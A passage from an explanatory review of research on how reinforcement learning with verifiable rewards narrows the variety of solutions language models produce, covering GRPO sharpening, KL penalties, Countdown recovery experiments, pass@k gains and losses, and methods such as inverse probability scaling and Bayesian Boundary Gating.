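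Random sampling can also start the process. In a test with no KL penalty, Lochab and colleagues gave three correct outputs the same starting probability. GRPO amplified whichever one happened to appear more often, so the output that came to dominate was arbitrary. This randomness may partly explain why Moussa and colleagues' SQL models sometimes settled on strategies that the base model had rarely used.

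GRPO stops concentrating probability on a problem's common solution once every rollout is correct, but dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the last updates before that point. If seven of eight rollouts are correct, each of the seven gets an advantage of 0.38, compared with 0.125 without the division. So training on a problem that the model has nearly mastered can still increase the common solution's lead over rare ones.

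*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes two biases in RL with a KL penalty. Correct responses that were more likely before RL are more likely to gain probability, and their gains are larger, in proportion to their original probability. Only the first bias necessarily makes the model more lopsided. In the running example, gains of 0.81 and 0.09 are proportional to the original probabilities, so the ratio stays at 9 to 1.

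### Dividing rewards by frequency

Sinha and colleagues remove the factor *p_i* by dividing each reward by the probability of its outcome, a method they call inverse probability scaling. Their version of GRPO estimates that probability as the outcome's share of the rollouts in the group. Suppose eight rollouts contain four copies of a common solution, one copy of a rare one and three wrong answers. Each common copy gets a reward of 1 ÷ (4/8) = 2 and the rare one gets 1 ÷ (1/8) = 8, so the total reward for each solution is 8. A limit on the scaling prevents very rare outcomes from destabilising training.

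Tests of the method on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with several valid hypotheses each, measured the share of valid hypotheses that the trained models produced.

| Task | GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal graphs | 16% | 44% |
| 3D reconstruction | 32% | 90% |
| Boolean programs | 10% | 61% |

These are large gains, but the method works only if a program can check whether two responses have the same outcome. If every differently worded proof counts as its own outcome, each has a share of 1/8 and the scaling favours none of them. Counting only the final number treats all correct proofs as one outcome. The method also cannot help a solution that never appears in a group. Larger groups should include more rare outcomes, but the results on causal graphs did not improve steadily as groups grew. With one setting of the limit, the share was 44% with 16 rollouts,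 26% with 32 and 42% with 64.

The scaling also changes the equilibrium of training, making each outcome's probability proportional to its reward. An answer that scores 0.5 therefore stays half as likely as one that scores 1. This is harmless with pass-or-fail rewards, because wrong answers score 0, but under RLHF it would leave a lot of probability on mediocre responses.

### Models that cannot represent the optimum

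A real model may not be able to represent the KL-penalised optimum, which can be any distribution over responses. Dymetman considers pass-or-fail rewards as β shrinks towards zero. The optimum then approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the model before RL with its wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled. To match the filtered model exactly, a language model would have to compute at every token how likely each continuation is to end in a correct answer, which is much harder than memorising one correct response.

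Dymetman's example uses sequences of three digits, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last digits match, which is true of 9 of the 27 possible sequences. The trained policy chooses each digit using only the previous one, so its choice of the last digit can't depend on the first unless the middle digit repeats it. At β = 0.2, the best policy Dymetman's optimiser found put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. The filtered model would give about 49% to the six correct sequences whose middle digit differs from the other two.

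Dymetman also fitted a policy of the same limited kind to match the filtered model. It stayed much closer to that model but was correct only about 39% of the time. In this example, a weak KL penalty trades variety for accuracy because the policy cannot have both. Large language models are far less limited than this policy because they see the whole context. For some correctness checks, no model that writes one token at a time can match the filtered model exactly, but nobody has measured how much this matters in mathematics or code. Dymetman presents the argument as a qualitative prediction about large language models, not a proof.

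### How training on one problem affects another

The analyses so far treat each problem separately. A real model uses the same weights for every problem, so an update on one changes its answers to others. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, approximate the effect of training on response *y* to problem *x* on the probability of response *y′* to problem *x′*:

$$\Delta \log \pi(y' \mid x') \approx \eta\, A(x,y)\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y' \mid x')$$

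Rewarding *y* makes *y′* more likely if the dot product of the two gradients is positive, and less likely if it is negative. This decrease can happen even if *y′* is a correct answer to a problem that was not in the batch. A rare solution seldom appears in rollouts, so it gets few direct rewards to offset such decreases.

To measure this, Nguyen and colleagues sampled four responses per training problem from each model before RL, then tracked the probabilities of the correct responses during training on about 40,000 mathematics problems. These probabilities fell steadily. Average pass@256 on four benchmarks dropped below its original level after about 300 steps, and larger drops in the probability of correct solutions went with larger drops in pass@128. This measure does not fully isolate interference between problems, because a given text also becomes less likely if the model rewords the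 same solution.

Their clearest example concerns Qwen2.5-Math models, which can solve a problem by writing code or by reasoning in ordinary language. On the training problems, ordinary language was more accurate at first, and RL gradually made the model abandon code. On Minerva, however, code had been more accurate. The 7B model's pass@1 there rose from 11.6% to 29.4%, while its pass@256 fell from 66.9% to 60.7%. RL can thus make a model stop using a method even on problems where it works well, because another method works better on the training set.

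*ReSI-Math* (2026) reports a more extreme case, from training on one problem at a time. Retraining a model on one problem raised its score on that problem from 11 correct rollouts out of 16 to all 16, but its score on a related family of problems that it had already mastered fell from 64 out of 64 to 23 out of 64. Accuracy on a broader development set fell from 78.1% to 75.0%. Ordinary training mixes many problems in each batch, which should make swings this large less common.

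### A theory of strategy collapse

In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) build a broader theory on the same dot products. They define a strategy as a group of responses that updates affect in nearly the same way. In a check on MATH-500, updates had much more similar effects on solutions that used the same recognisable method than on solutions that used different ones.

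In this theory, how quickly a strategy becomes more common depends on the combined updates from all the training problems. Brute-force calculation may work on many problems and be reinforced by updates on all of them, while a specialised trick is reinforced on only a few. Two solutions that earn the same reward on one problem can therefore spread at different rates, even if they start out equally common.

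Huang and colleagues prove that GRPO and two related algorithms, DAPO and GSPO, will with high probability concentrate nearly all of the probability for each problem on one strategy. The proof assumes that:

- accuracy stays above 0% and below 100%
- the learning rate is very small compared with the clipping range and the inverse of the response length
- no two strategies have exactly the same growth rate
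- the links between responses stay nearly constant while the strategies compete

The last assumption is a strong one for a model whose weights are changing.

According to a second theorem, a model needs a minimum number of usable strategies across a benchmark to maintain its accuracy. Huang and colleagues combine the two results to explain why accuracy suddenly collapsed late in many of their training runs. This explanation is harder to accept because, in Lochab and colleagues' analysis, a policy that uses a single correct solution to each problem has a perfect score, and no update moves it away from those solutions. In Yue and colleagues' longer GRPO run, coverage also shrank while pass@1 kept rising. Narrowing can evidently continue for hundreds of steps without destroying accuracy, so the sudden collapses may have other causes, such as numerical instability.

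### Does a KL penalty help?

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows that if the reference model gives every option a nonzero probability, so does the KL-penalised optimum, and concludes that the policy cannot collapse. The mathematics is right, but the probability of a rare option could still fall to 10⁻⁴³, which is too low for it to be sampled in practice. The other analyses apply stricter standards or study different stages of the problem.

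| Analysis | What it studies | Conclusion about a KL penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* | The exact optimum | Keeps every option possible |
| GX-Chen and colleagues | The exact optimum | Never evens out equally rewarded answers; if weak, favours the top-scoring ones heavily |
| Sinha and colleagues | Gradient steps on softmax scores | Opposes collapse without removing its cause |
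| Dymetman | A model that cannot represent the optimum | If weak, leads to collapse |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Training runs on mathematics | The usual reverse version gives little protection to responses the policy has stopped producing |
| Huang and colleagues | Strategies with unequal growth rates | Fails if the differences are large compared with β |

The optimum under the penalty would preserve the ratio between equally rewarded solutions, but it is hard to reach with a penalty of the usual size. The penalty in effect adds −β log(π/π_ref) to each response's reward. In the softmax example at 99% accuracy, the ratio of the common solution to the rare one is 26 times its original value. At β = 0.001, the penalty would then favour the rare solution by only 0.003, compared with the difference of 1 between right and wrong answers. The penalty also acts directly on the rare solution only when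 a rollout contains it, which would happen in about 3% of groups of eight.

A much larger β would pull the model more strongly toward its starting distribution, but it would also limit accuracy. By Dymetman's formula, a model that starts at 10% accuracy has an optimum of 90% when β is 0.23. That is more than 200 times the coefficient of 0.001 that Yue and colleagues tested.

Experiments provide little evidence that the usual small penalties help. In GX-Chen and colleagues' task with two numbers, ordinary runs collapsed with coefficients from 0.001 to 0.03. None of these analyses readily explains why a penalty made the problem worse in experiments by Yue and colleagues and by Kirk and colleagues.

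## Where in a response are alternatives lost, and can they be recovered?

In the small models studied most closely, much of the loss happens near the start of a response. After RL, these models no longer begin certain solutions, but they can often finish them if given the first step. How often they succeed depends on how rare the solution had become and how much work remains.

### Starting a solution and completing it

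The most direct evidence comes from *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, which studies the number game Countdown. Each problem gives three or four numbers and a target, which the player must reach by using every number exactly once with addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and brackets. For example, 4, 5, 7 and 9 can make 24 as 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 or as 4 × 9 − 5 − 7. By trying every possible expression, a program can list all the solutions, including ones the model never finds.

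The researchers grouped solutions by their opening, meaning the first number and the first operation. Both solutions above open with "4 ×". The chance of solving a problem through an opening *b* is then a product of two factors, which they call access and execution:

$$P(\text{solve through } b) = P(\text{start with } b) \times P(\text{complete} \mid \text{started with } b)$$

If a model starts with *b* 10% of the time and completes half of those attempts, it solves the problem that way once in 20 responses. If RL cuts the starting rate to 0.1% and the model still completes half of its attempts, this falls to once in 2,000 responses. Researchers can measure the completion rate separately by supplying the opening and letting the model continue.

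### Coverage rises before it falls

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO and sampled 320 responses to each of 150 new problems at several points in training. Solution coverage here is the share of a problem's listed solutions that appear at least once in the responses, averaged over problems.

| Training step | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Solution coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 0.001 | 0.228 | 0.097 |
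| 25 | 0.005 | 0.416 | 0.189 |
| 50 | 0.051 | 0.596 | 0.337 |
| 75 | 0.129 | 0.543 | 0.283 |
| 150 | 0.323 | 0.457 | 0.152 |
| 275 | 0.285 | 0.385 | 0.111 |

Solution coverage more than tripled in the first 50 training steps, but the base model's low coverage is poor evidence of which solutions it could find, because fewer than 3% of its responses followed the required format. The researchers therefore measured narrowing from step 50. By step 275, pass@1 had risen from 0.051 to 0.285, while coverage had fallen by two-thirds, from 0.337 to 0.111.

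Part of the fall came from problems the model stopped solving. It solved 91 problems at least once at step 50, but at step 275 it solved only 58 of them and no new ones. Coverage on those 58 also fell, from 0.564 to 0.286.

A second run, which another developer trained with GRPO from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, narrowed similarly. Between steps 25 and 450, its pass@1 rose from 0.121 to 0.429 and its solution coverage fell from 0.467 to 0.268.

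A short response limit may exaggerate the PPO model's losses. At step 275, only 29.0% of its responses contained a readable answer, and nearly all of those answers were right. The test allowed 256 tokens per response, compared with 1,024 in training, so the model may often have run out of tokens while still trying combinations. A short limit cannot explain the narrowing in general, however, because the GRPO test allowed 1,024 tokens and about 94% of that model's late responses had the right format.

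### Supplying the missing opening

To test execution, the researchers began the model's response with a phrase such as "Let me try: 4 *" and counted how often the model completed a valid solution. At step 275, the rate was 0.212 with this opening, compared with 0.018 without it. Choosing the remaining steps at random would have given a rate of about 0.070.

Given the same openings, the model at step 50 completed only 0.113 of them. RL had therefore made the model better at finishing these solutions, even though it now rarely started them.

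Some of the recovery may depend little on the particular opening. In the PPO test, the rate of valid solutions of any kind also rose, from 0.060 to 0.261. In the GRPO run, supplying an opening raised completions through it only from 0.104 to 0.188, and total successes fell to 35%, from 43% without help.

Recovery also depends on how much arithmetic remains after the opening. On 82 four-number problems, the late PPO model completed only 0.049 of the supplied openings, compared with 0.013 for random choices. Three-number problems, which need only one more operation after the opening, presumably account for most of the average recovery.

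A stricter test used 28 openings that the model had chosen at least 5% of the time at step 50 but never in 320 responses at step 275. When the researchers supplied these openings, the step-275 model completed 53% and the step-50 model completed 48%, a difference well within the margin of error. RL had stopped the model from choosing these openings without removing its ability to complete them.

The 33 problems that the PPO model had stopped solving, even with 2,048 attempts each, are harder to interpret. When the researchers added a workable opening to its failed attempts, the model completed a solution with that opening 17.6% of the time. But it also reached a valid solution 11.7% of the time when it continued from a failed attempt with no arithmetic added, so a missing opening cannot be the whole reason for the failures. The extra room to continue may also have helped.

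### Where the probabilities changed

The researchers also measured how RL changed the probability of solutions their program had written. Between steps 25 and 275, the per-token probability of the text before the first arithmetic operation fell by a factor of about 90, while that of the text after it fell by a factor of only about 1.3.

The per-token comparison exaggerates the difference over a whole solution, because there are more tokens after the opening than in it. In total, the opening became about 5,000 times less likely and the rest about 21 times less likely. Some of the drop may reflect the program's wording, which the late model might avoid even when it uses the same arithmetic.

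*Sparse but Critical* (2026) measured how RL changed next-token probabilities in models with up to 32 billion parameters. The probabilities were almost unchanged at more than 83% of positions in one version of Qwen2.5-32B and more than 98% in another. On average, the changes were largest near the start of a response, but individual responses also had large changes elsewhere.

Some alternatives disappear in the middle of a response. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) counted how often a model proposed a hypothesis or backtracked to an earlier step. Over 20 steps of RL on puzzles, both became 95–98% less common while the model solved more puzzles. On hard mathematics problems, backtracking fell by 80%. A model that rarely backtracks has fewer chances to switch methods when its first one fails, even if its responses still start in varied ways.

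### Reopening solutions without supplying them

A user usually doesn't know which opening is missing, so the researchers tried several general methods on the late PPO model, using 64 responses to each of 100 problems.

| Method | Pass@1 | Solution coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 0.278 | 0.111 |
| Ask for a different valid method | 0.282 | 0.125 |
| Raise the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 | 0.264 | 0.127 |
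| Mix in the step-50 model's next-token scores while reasoning | 0.277 | 0.124 |
| Average the weights of layers 20–28 with those from step 50 | 0.305 | 0.152 |
| Take half the responses from the step-50 model | 0.161 | 0.211 |

Asking the model for another method barely helped. Blending in earlier weights raised coverage by 37% with no sign of a loss in accuracy. Taking half the responses from the earlier model recovered more solutions, but pass@1 fell sharply because that model is much less accurate.

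*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* overstates the contrast between surface changes, which it says fail, and changes to early reasoning, which it says succeed. Asking for another method, a surface change, gained 0.014, slightly more than the 0.013 from mixing next-token scores, which the study counts as a success.

Temperature also did better in a separate test with more settings and 320 responses per problem. At a temperature of 2.0, with a filter that removed very unlikely tokens, coverage rose from 0.108 to 0.194, while pass@1 fell from 0.284 to 0.238. Coverage was still far below the 0.337 at step 50, but this setting recovered a substantial part of the loss without using weights from earlier in training.

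### From number puzzles to mathematics

For ordinary mathematics, the researchers used the first complete calculation in a response as a rough substitute for its opening. They compared Qwen2.5-7B with its SimpleRL version on six benchmarks. Pass@64 barely changed, from 0.754 to 0.760, while the entropy of the first calculation fell by 30%. In the 14-billion-parameter models, this entropy fell by 41%. The drop was even larger among correct GSM8K solutions, so fewer mistakes do not explain it.

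One GSM8K problem asks how many cookies Henry baked last year. He planned to bake twice as many this year, made 15 more than planned, dropped 5 and had 110 left. In 10 of its 59 correct responses, the base model worked backwards from 110, adding the 5 dropped cookies to get 115, subtracting the 15 extra to get 100, and halving that to get 50. The SimpleRL model never did this in 64 responses, 53 of which set up the same equation.

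The trained SimpleRL model could usually reach a right answer from a first calculation that the base model had used but that it had not produced itself in 64 attempts. When the researchers supplied these calculations, it succeeded 85% of the time on GSM8K and 71% on MATH500. It may not have kept to the other method, however, since a model can write down an unfamiliar calculation and then go back to its usual equation.

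Longer solutions are also harder to complete. On 534 four-number Countdown problems, the researchers supplied partial solutions of different lengths. The late model's advantage over the step-50 model shrank as more of the solution remained. A Countdown solution has only 6 to 10 tokens of calculation after the opening, whereas a mathematics response may continue for hundreds or thousands.

### Borrowing a few tokens from the RL-trained model

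Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, started instead with the base model's varied responses and asked how many of the RL-trained model's choices the base model would need to become as accurate. Their main experiment used Qwen3-4B-Base and a version they had trained with GRPO, tested on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025.

At every position, both models receive the response so far. If their most likely next tokens match, the software samples a token from the base model. If they differ, it uses the RL-trained model's most likely token. The tokens differed at about 4% of positions, yet pass@1 rose from the base model's 10.0% to 18.4%, which is 90.5% of the gain that took the RL-trained model to 19.3%.

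A larger run compared the models with more attempts.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@64 | Pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| RL-trained model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Base model with borrowed tokens | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |

The combined model kept nearly all of the RL-trained model's accuracy and solved more problems when given 256 attempts. Mixing whole responses from the two models did not have this effect. When 92% of responses came from the RL-trained model and 8% from the base model, pass@1 was also 19.0%, but pass@256 was only 61.5%. An 8-billion-parameter pair showed a similar pattern, with the combined model at 72.5%, the base model at 68.3% and the RL-trained model at 66.8%.

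So most of the gain in accuracy does not require the loss of variety that came with it. The size of the benefit at 256 attempts is less certain. The combined model's lead over the RL-trained model is about seven problems, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 11.0 percentage points, and the interval for its lead over the base model includes zero. Zhang and colleagues also graded only final answers, and the combined model gave more different answers per problem than the RL-trained model, which made it more likely to get AIME answers right by chance.

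Responses averaged about 6,200 tokens, so borrowing four per cent of them meant roughly 250 tokens per response, each of which influenced what the base model wrote next. The method requires too much computation for ordinary use because both models must run at every step.

### How much does the first word matter?

The RL-trained model usually began with "Alright", and the first borrowed token was always that word. Zhang and colleagues then made the base model begin with "Alright", with no other help. Pass@1 rose from 10.0% to 13.2%, which was 35% of the gain from RL. The exact share is uncertain because the base model's score varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% across runs.

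The later borrowed tokens added another 5.2 points. Most changed ordinary words or phrasing, and no simple rule reproduced their effect. For instance, the RL-trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking a result, but forcing the base model to write "Wait" at similar places cut pass@1 to 4.5%. This was probably because it interrupted sound reasoning as well as mistakes.

In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect from the opening of a response. Olmo-3-7B's pass@1 on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78% when its response began with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay". The RL-trained version scored 75%. Beginning with "Alright," raised Qwen3-14B's score from 72% to 87%.

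These words work because of what followed them in the training data. In the last part of Olmo's pretraining, "Okay" began 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples. Wang and colleagues repeated a shortened version of that stage with every "okay" replaced by "chicken". When responses began with "Chicken", accuracy rose from 2.4% to 37.2%. An opening can therefore select a style of response that the base model can already produce.

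The two experiments differ in their models, prompts, response length limits and RL runs, so it isn't clear why the opening recovered only 35% of the gain in one of them. Both mainly measured accuracy, and a word that makes the model reason carefully does not necessarily bring back a particular rare method.

### Sharpening the base model without training

If RL only made likely responses more likely, a suitable way of sampling from the base model should give the same accuracy without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed such a method, called power sampling. It aims to draw whole responses from the distribution

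$$\pi_\alpha(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha > 1$$

Power sampling sharpens the distribution over complete solutions, whereas lowering the temperature sharpens one token at a time. Suppose opening A leads to a single solution with probability 0.4, while opening B leads to three solutions with probability 0.2 each. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of B at the first step from 60% to 69%. Power sampling with α = 2 squares the probabilities of complete solutions, giving weights of 0.16 for A and 3 × 0.04 = 0.12 for B, so it samples A 57% of the time.

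Calculating this distribution exactly would require summing over all possible responses. Karan and Du approximate it by repeatedly regenerating a response from a random point and deciding whether to keep the new version, based mostly on each version's probability under the base model. This took about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 69.0% at a low temperature, 74.8% with power sampling and 78.5% after GRPO. Power sampling also matched the base model's pass@k at large *k*, which GRPO did not.

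That last result is surprising because the target distribution should be much narrower. At α = 4, the setting they used, a 9-to-1 probability ratio between two solutions would become 6,561 to 1. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) suggests this is because practical samplers never reach the target distribution. They mostly search for high-probability responses, and picking the most probable of several samples gave similar accuracy in many tests.

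Talwar and colleagues then trained a model to match the target more closely. Pass@k fell as α increased, as expected. At α = 1.5, however, pass@k for large *k* was higher than the original model's. Mild sharpening may help because it removes small errors before it removes many correct alternatives.

Zhang and colleagues found that power sampling raised pass@1 by 2.4 to 3.5 points on MATH-500 for three base models, or about 18–27% of the gain from RL. On the harder AIME problems, it gave no consistent improvement and so did not reproduce the gain from RL. More responses also got stuck in repetition or ended without an answer. This is evidence against the idea that RL merely makes the base model's most probable responses more common. But the samplers do not reach their target distribution, which may partly explain the failure.

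### Suppressed or erased?

A solution is suppressed if the trained model can still complete it but almost never starts it, and erased if the model cannot complete it even with a suitable start. When given openings, the trained model completed many Countdown solutions using only its own weights, which shows that they had been suppressed. Recovering variety by blending in an earlier model's weights or borrowing its tokens is weaker evidence of suppression, because the variety may come from the earlier model.

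When researchers gave the late Countdown model 276 openings from a larger set of problems, all of which it never used on its own, it completed only 8.7% of them, compared with 53% of the 28 openings that had once been fairly common. Without the same measurement from before RL, we can't tell how many of the rarer solutions the model lost and how many it could never complete.

Suppressed alternatives can be almost as hard to find by sampling as erased ones. Of 337 openings that were absent from 512 responses per problem, 336 were also absent from the next 512. A test based only on repeated sampling can therefore miss abilities that a short hint would reveal. More RL may not bring the missing openings back either. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) found that when a model stopped producing correct responses to problems it used to solve, those problems no longer gave it anything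 to learn from.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to larger models. The Countdown runs used 3-billion-parameter models, and the PPO run generated only one rollout per problem at a time, with no KL penalty, which makes the loss of rare solutions unusually likely. First calculations also became less varied at 14 billion parameters, but the loss was small in Olmo 3, where RL followed supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Its entropy over first calculations fell from 1.19 nats after fine-tuning to 1.14 after RL.

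Recovery is also unusually easy to test in Countdown, because a program can list every valid opening and little work remains after the opening. In research mathematics or a long programming task, the missing idea may come halfway through the solution, and an evaluator may not know what hint to give.

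## Can RL teach solutions that the base model almost never produces?

RL can sometimes teach such solutions, if "almost never" refers to a stated number of attempts. RL-trained models have solved problems that their starting models failed on hundreds or thousands of attempts. In most public comparisons, though, RL-trained models newly failed more problems than they newly solved. The clearest gains are on long problems made of short steps that the starting model could already do sometimes.

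### What counts as new

A language model gives every token a probability above zero, although a sampling filter such as top-p can reduce some to zero. Without such a filter, the base model could in principle produce any response, so RL cannot add one that was impossible before. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) therefore considers whether a model's chance of solving a problem is above some small threshold. In practice, it counts a problem as within reach if the model solves it at least once in *n* attempts.

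The answer depends heavily on *n*, the number of times the base model attempts the problem. If all *n* attempts fail, the model's true success rate is probably below 3/*n*, the usual 95% upper bound. After 128 failures, the rate could still be as high as 2.3%, and a model with that rate would solve the problem at least once in most sets of 50 attempts. After 8,192 failures, the bound is about 0.04%.

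### Problems gained and lost

The best-known claim that RL can go beyond the base model comes from ProRL, a 2025 project in which Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for an unusually long time. They started from a distilled model, used GRPO with a KL penalty, and periodically replaced the reference model with a newer copy of the policy. Four ProRL researchers also worked on *The Invisible Leash?*, which tested the resulting models problem by problem.

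Wu and colleagues sampled up to 16,384 responses per problem from each trained model and its starting model, then sorted the problems into four groups. Their benchmarks cover mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and factual questions, but they tested OLMo 2 only on mathematics, with 256 responses per problem.

| RL-trained model | Solved by both models | Newly solved | No longer solved | Solved by neither |
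| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Losses outnumbered gains in all eight models tested. Random sampling would produce some gains and losses even in an unchanged model, but in roughly equal numbers. Chance could easily produce Phi-4's 16 gains and 23 losses, but not ProRL's 48 gains and 175 losses.

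The ProRL counts still make RL look worse at reaching new problems than it was, because the starting model had solved about three times as many problems as it had failed, so it could lose many more than it could gain. After ProRL training, the model no longer solved 6.8% of the problems it had solved before, and it solved 5.7% of those it had failed.

Of the 48 newly solved problems, 39 were outside mathematics. An earlier version of ProRL solved more than its starting model at every number of attempts on three kinds of puzzle, including colouring a graph of 20 points. On another graph-colouring task, RL raised pass@1 from 12% to 96%, but the models before and after RL both solved every problem within 2,048 attempts. On a task that involves counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28% of problems in one attempt, compared with 4% for its starting model, but after 1,024 attempts it had solved 30%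 and the starting model 40%.

The very large samples are less useful for AIME because Wu and colleagues graded only the final answer, and random guessing would find almost every answer within 8,192 attempts. On AIME 2024, the starting model solved 93.3% of the problems within that many attempts and ProRL solved 83.3%, a difference of three problems.

Some of the gains do seem to reflect a real change in the model. Wu and colleagues measured the perplexity of DeepSeek-R1's solutions to olympiad problems. For the problems that only ProRL solved, perplexity fell from 1.41 under the starting model to 1.28 under ProRL, so RL had made those solutions more likely. For the problems that neither model solved, perplexity rose from 1.62 to 1.94.

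### Training on problems the model already solves

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that RL does teach models to solve new problems, but that losses on other problems hide these gains. They attribute the losses to continued training on problems that the model can already solve.

The argument starts from the pass@*k* formula for a single problem. Differentiating it with respect to the success rate *p* gives the value of a small improvement:

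$$\frac{d}{dp}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right] = k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

For *k* = 256, this value is large only when *p* is very small.

| Success rate *p* | Pass@256 | Value of a small improvement | Chance of no success in 8 rollouts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 256 | 100% |
| 0.001 | 0.23 | 198 | 99% |
| 0.01 | 0.92 | 20 | 92% |
| 0.125 | 1 − 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 4 × 10⁻¹³ | 34% |

During training, the success rate on a problem can be estimated only from the rollouts. If one of eight is correct, the estimate is 1/8, and at that rate the probability that the model would fail 256 times in a row is about 10⁻¹⁵. Chen and colleagues conclude that any further update on such a problem is overtraining with respect to pass@256, since it can make the model more reliable on the problem but the problem already counts as solved.

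One success in eight rollouts is weaker evidence than this suggests. A problem with a true success rate of 1% will sometimes produce a correct rollout, and its pass@256 is only 0.92. The bigger weakness is that the derivative treats each problem separately. Training on a problem the model already solves can help it solve one it does not yet solve, as it did in the experiments on multi-step problems described below.

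Chen and colleagues tested the idea by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems from MATH for 20 epochs, or passes through the data, with eight rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. During training, the share of problems with seven or eight correct rollouts rose from 16.0% to 64.3%, so most of the later updates were on problems the model already solved nearly every time. The next table gives average scores on two other benchmarks, Minerva and OlympiadBench.

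| Stage | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 26.5% | 79.7% |
| Epoch 5 | 37.3% | 75.2% |
| Epoch 20 | 37.7% | 70.6% |

The first five epochs raised pass@1 by almost 11 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.5. The last 15 lowered pass@256 by another 4.6 points and raised pass@1 by only 0.4, which is good evidence that this run went on too long. Stopping after the first five epochs would have avoided only about half of the loss in pass@256.

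### How many of the newly solved problems are real?

On three benchmarks that were not part of training, the base model failed all 256 attempts at each of 265 problems. After two epochs of RL, the model solved 70 of them at least once. By epoch 20, it solved only 38 of them, and it no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems that the base model could solve.

A problem can look new just because the base model was unlucky the first time. Chen and colleagues calculate how easily this happens. Suppose a problem has no correct responses out of 256 before RL and *c* correct responses out of 256 afterwards. If RL changed nothing, the *c* correct responses could have fallen anywhere among the 512, and the chance that all of them fell in the second half is

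$$P(c) = \binom{256}{c} \Big/ \binom{512}{c}$$

This is 50% for one correct response and about 3% for five. Of the 70 problems gained by epoch 2, only three had five or more correct responses, and 43 had just one. At epoch 20, only three of the gained problems had five or more correct responses, while 32 of the lost problems had five or more before training. The losses are therefore much better established than the gains.

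Chen and colleagues also note that 68 of the 265 problems were solved at two or more consecutive checkpoints, which they consider hard to explain by luck. Lucky successes are an unlikely explanation, but chance failures by the base model would explain the result well. A model that solves a problem 0.5% of the time has a 28% chance of failing 256 times in a row. If its success rate then stayed the same, it would solve the problem at 72% of later checkpoints.

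### Updating only on failures

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues trained separate models, each updated only on problems with a set number of correct rollouts out of eight: zero, one, four or eight. The model updated only on problems with no correct rollouts ended with a higher pass@256 than the base model on both difficult benchmarks. For the other models, the more correct rollouts their training problems had, the worse they did.

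This result is surprising because a group of eight wrong responses contains no correct solution to reinforce, so the model would learn nothing from it under ordinary GRPO. Here, each wrong response got a reward of −1, so training made those responses less likely and shifted their probability to others, some of which were correct. The experiment suggests common wrong answers were crowding out rare correct ones. It is weaker evidence that RL taught the model a new method, since training never rewarded one.

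The base model could already solve many of these problems with enough samples. If its pass@256 on a problem is 0.99, it still has an 87% chance of producing no correct response in eight rollouts.

Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), the method that Chen and colleagues built on these findings, gives each problem a weight according to how much an improvement on it could still raise pass@*k*. Since the true success rate is unknown, BBG starts by treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely and updates this belief after seeing *m* successes in *n* rollouts. The expected value of a small improvement is then

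$$u(m; n, k) = k \prod_{j=1}^{k-1} \frac{n-m+j}{n+1+j}$$

With *k* = 256 and eight rollouts, 97% of the total weight would go to problems with no successes. Chen and colleagues used *k* = 16, which gives 67% to problems with no successes, 23% to those with one, 7% to those with two and 2% to those with three. BBG skips the update for problems with four or more successes. It also counts correct responses at 0.3 of their normal weight, a technique from an earlier method, W-RF.

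Each cell below gives pass@1 followed by pass@256, in per cent.

| Method | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | Minerva | AIME 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 64.5 / 96.2 | 28.5 / 78.5 | 24.4 / 80.9 | 7.4 / 53.3 |
| W-RF, 20 epochs | 76.5 / 94.4 | 38.5 / 73.7 | 38.9 / 77.9 | 9.7 / 53.3 |
| W-RF, stopped after 5 epochs | 74.0 / 96.6 | 36.3 / 77.4 | 36.0 / 79.4 | 9.1 / 53.3 |
| BBG | 75.6 / 96.6 | 37.1 / 78.5 | 37.1 / 81.1 | 9.9 / 63.3 |

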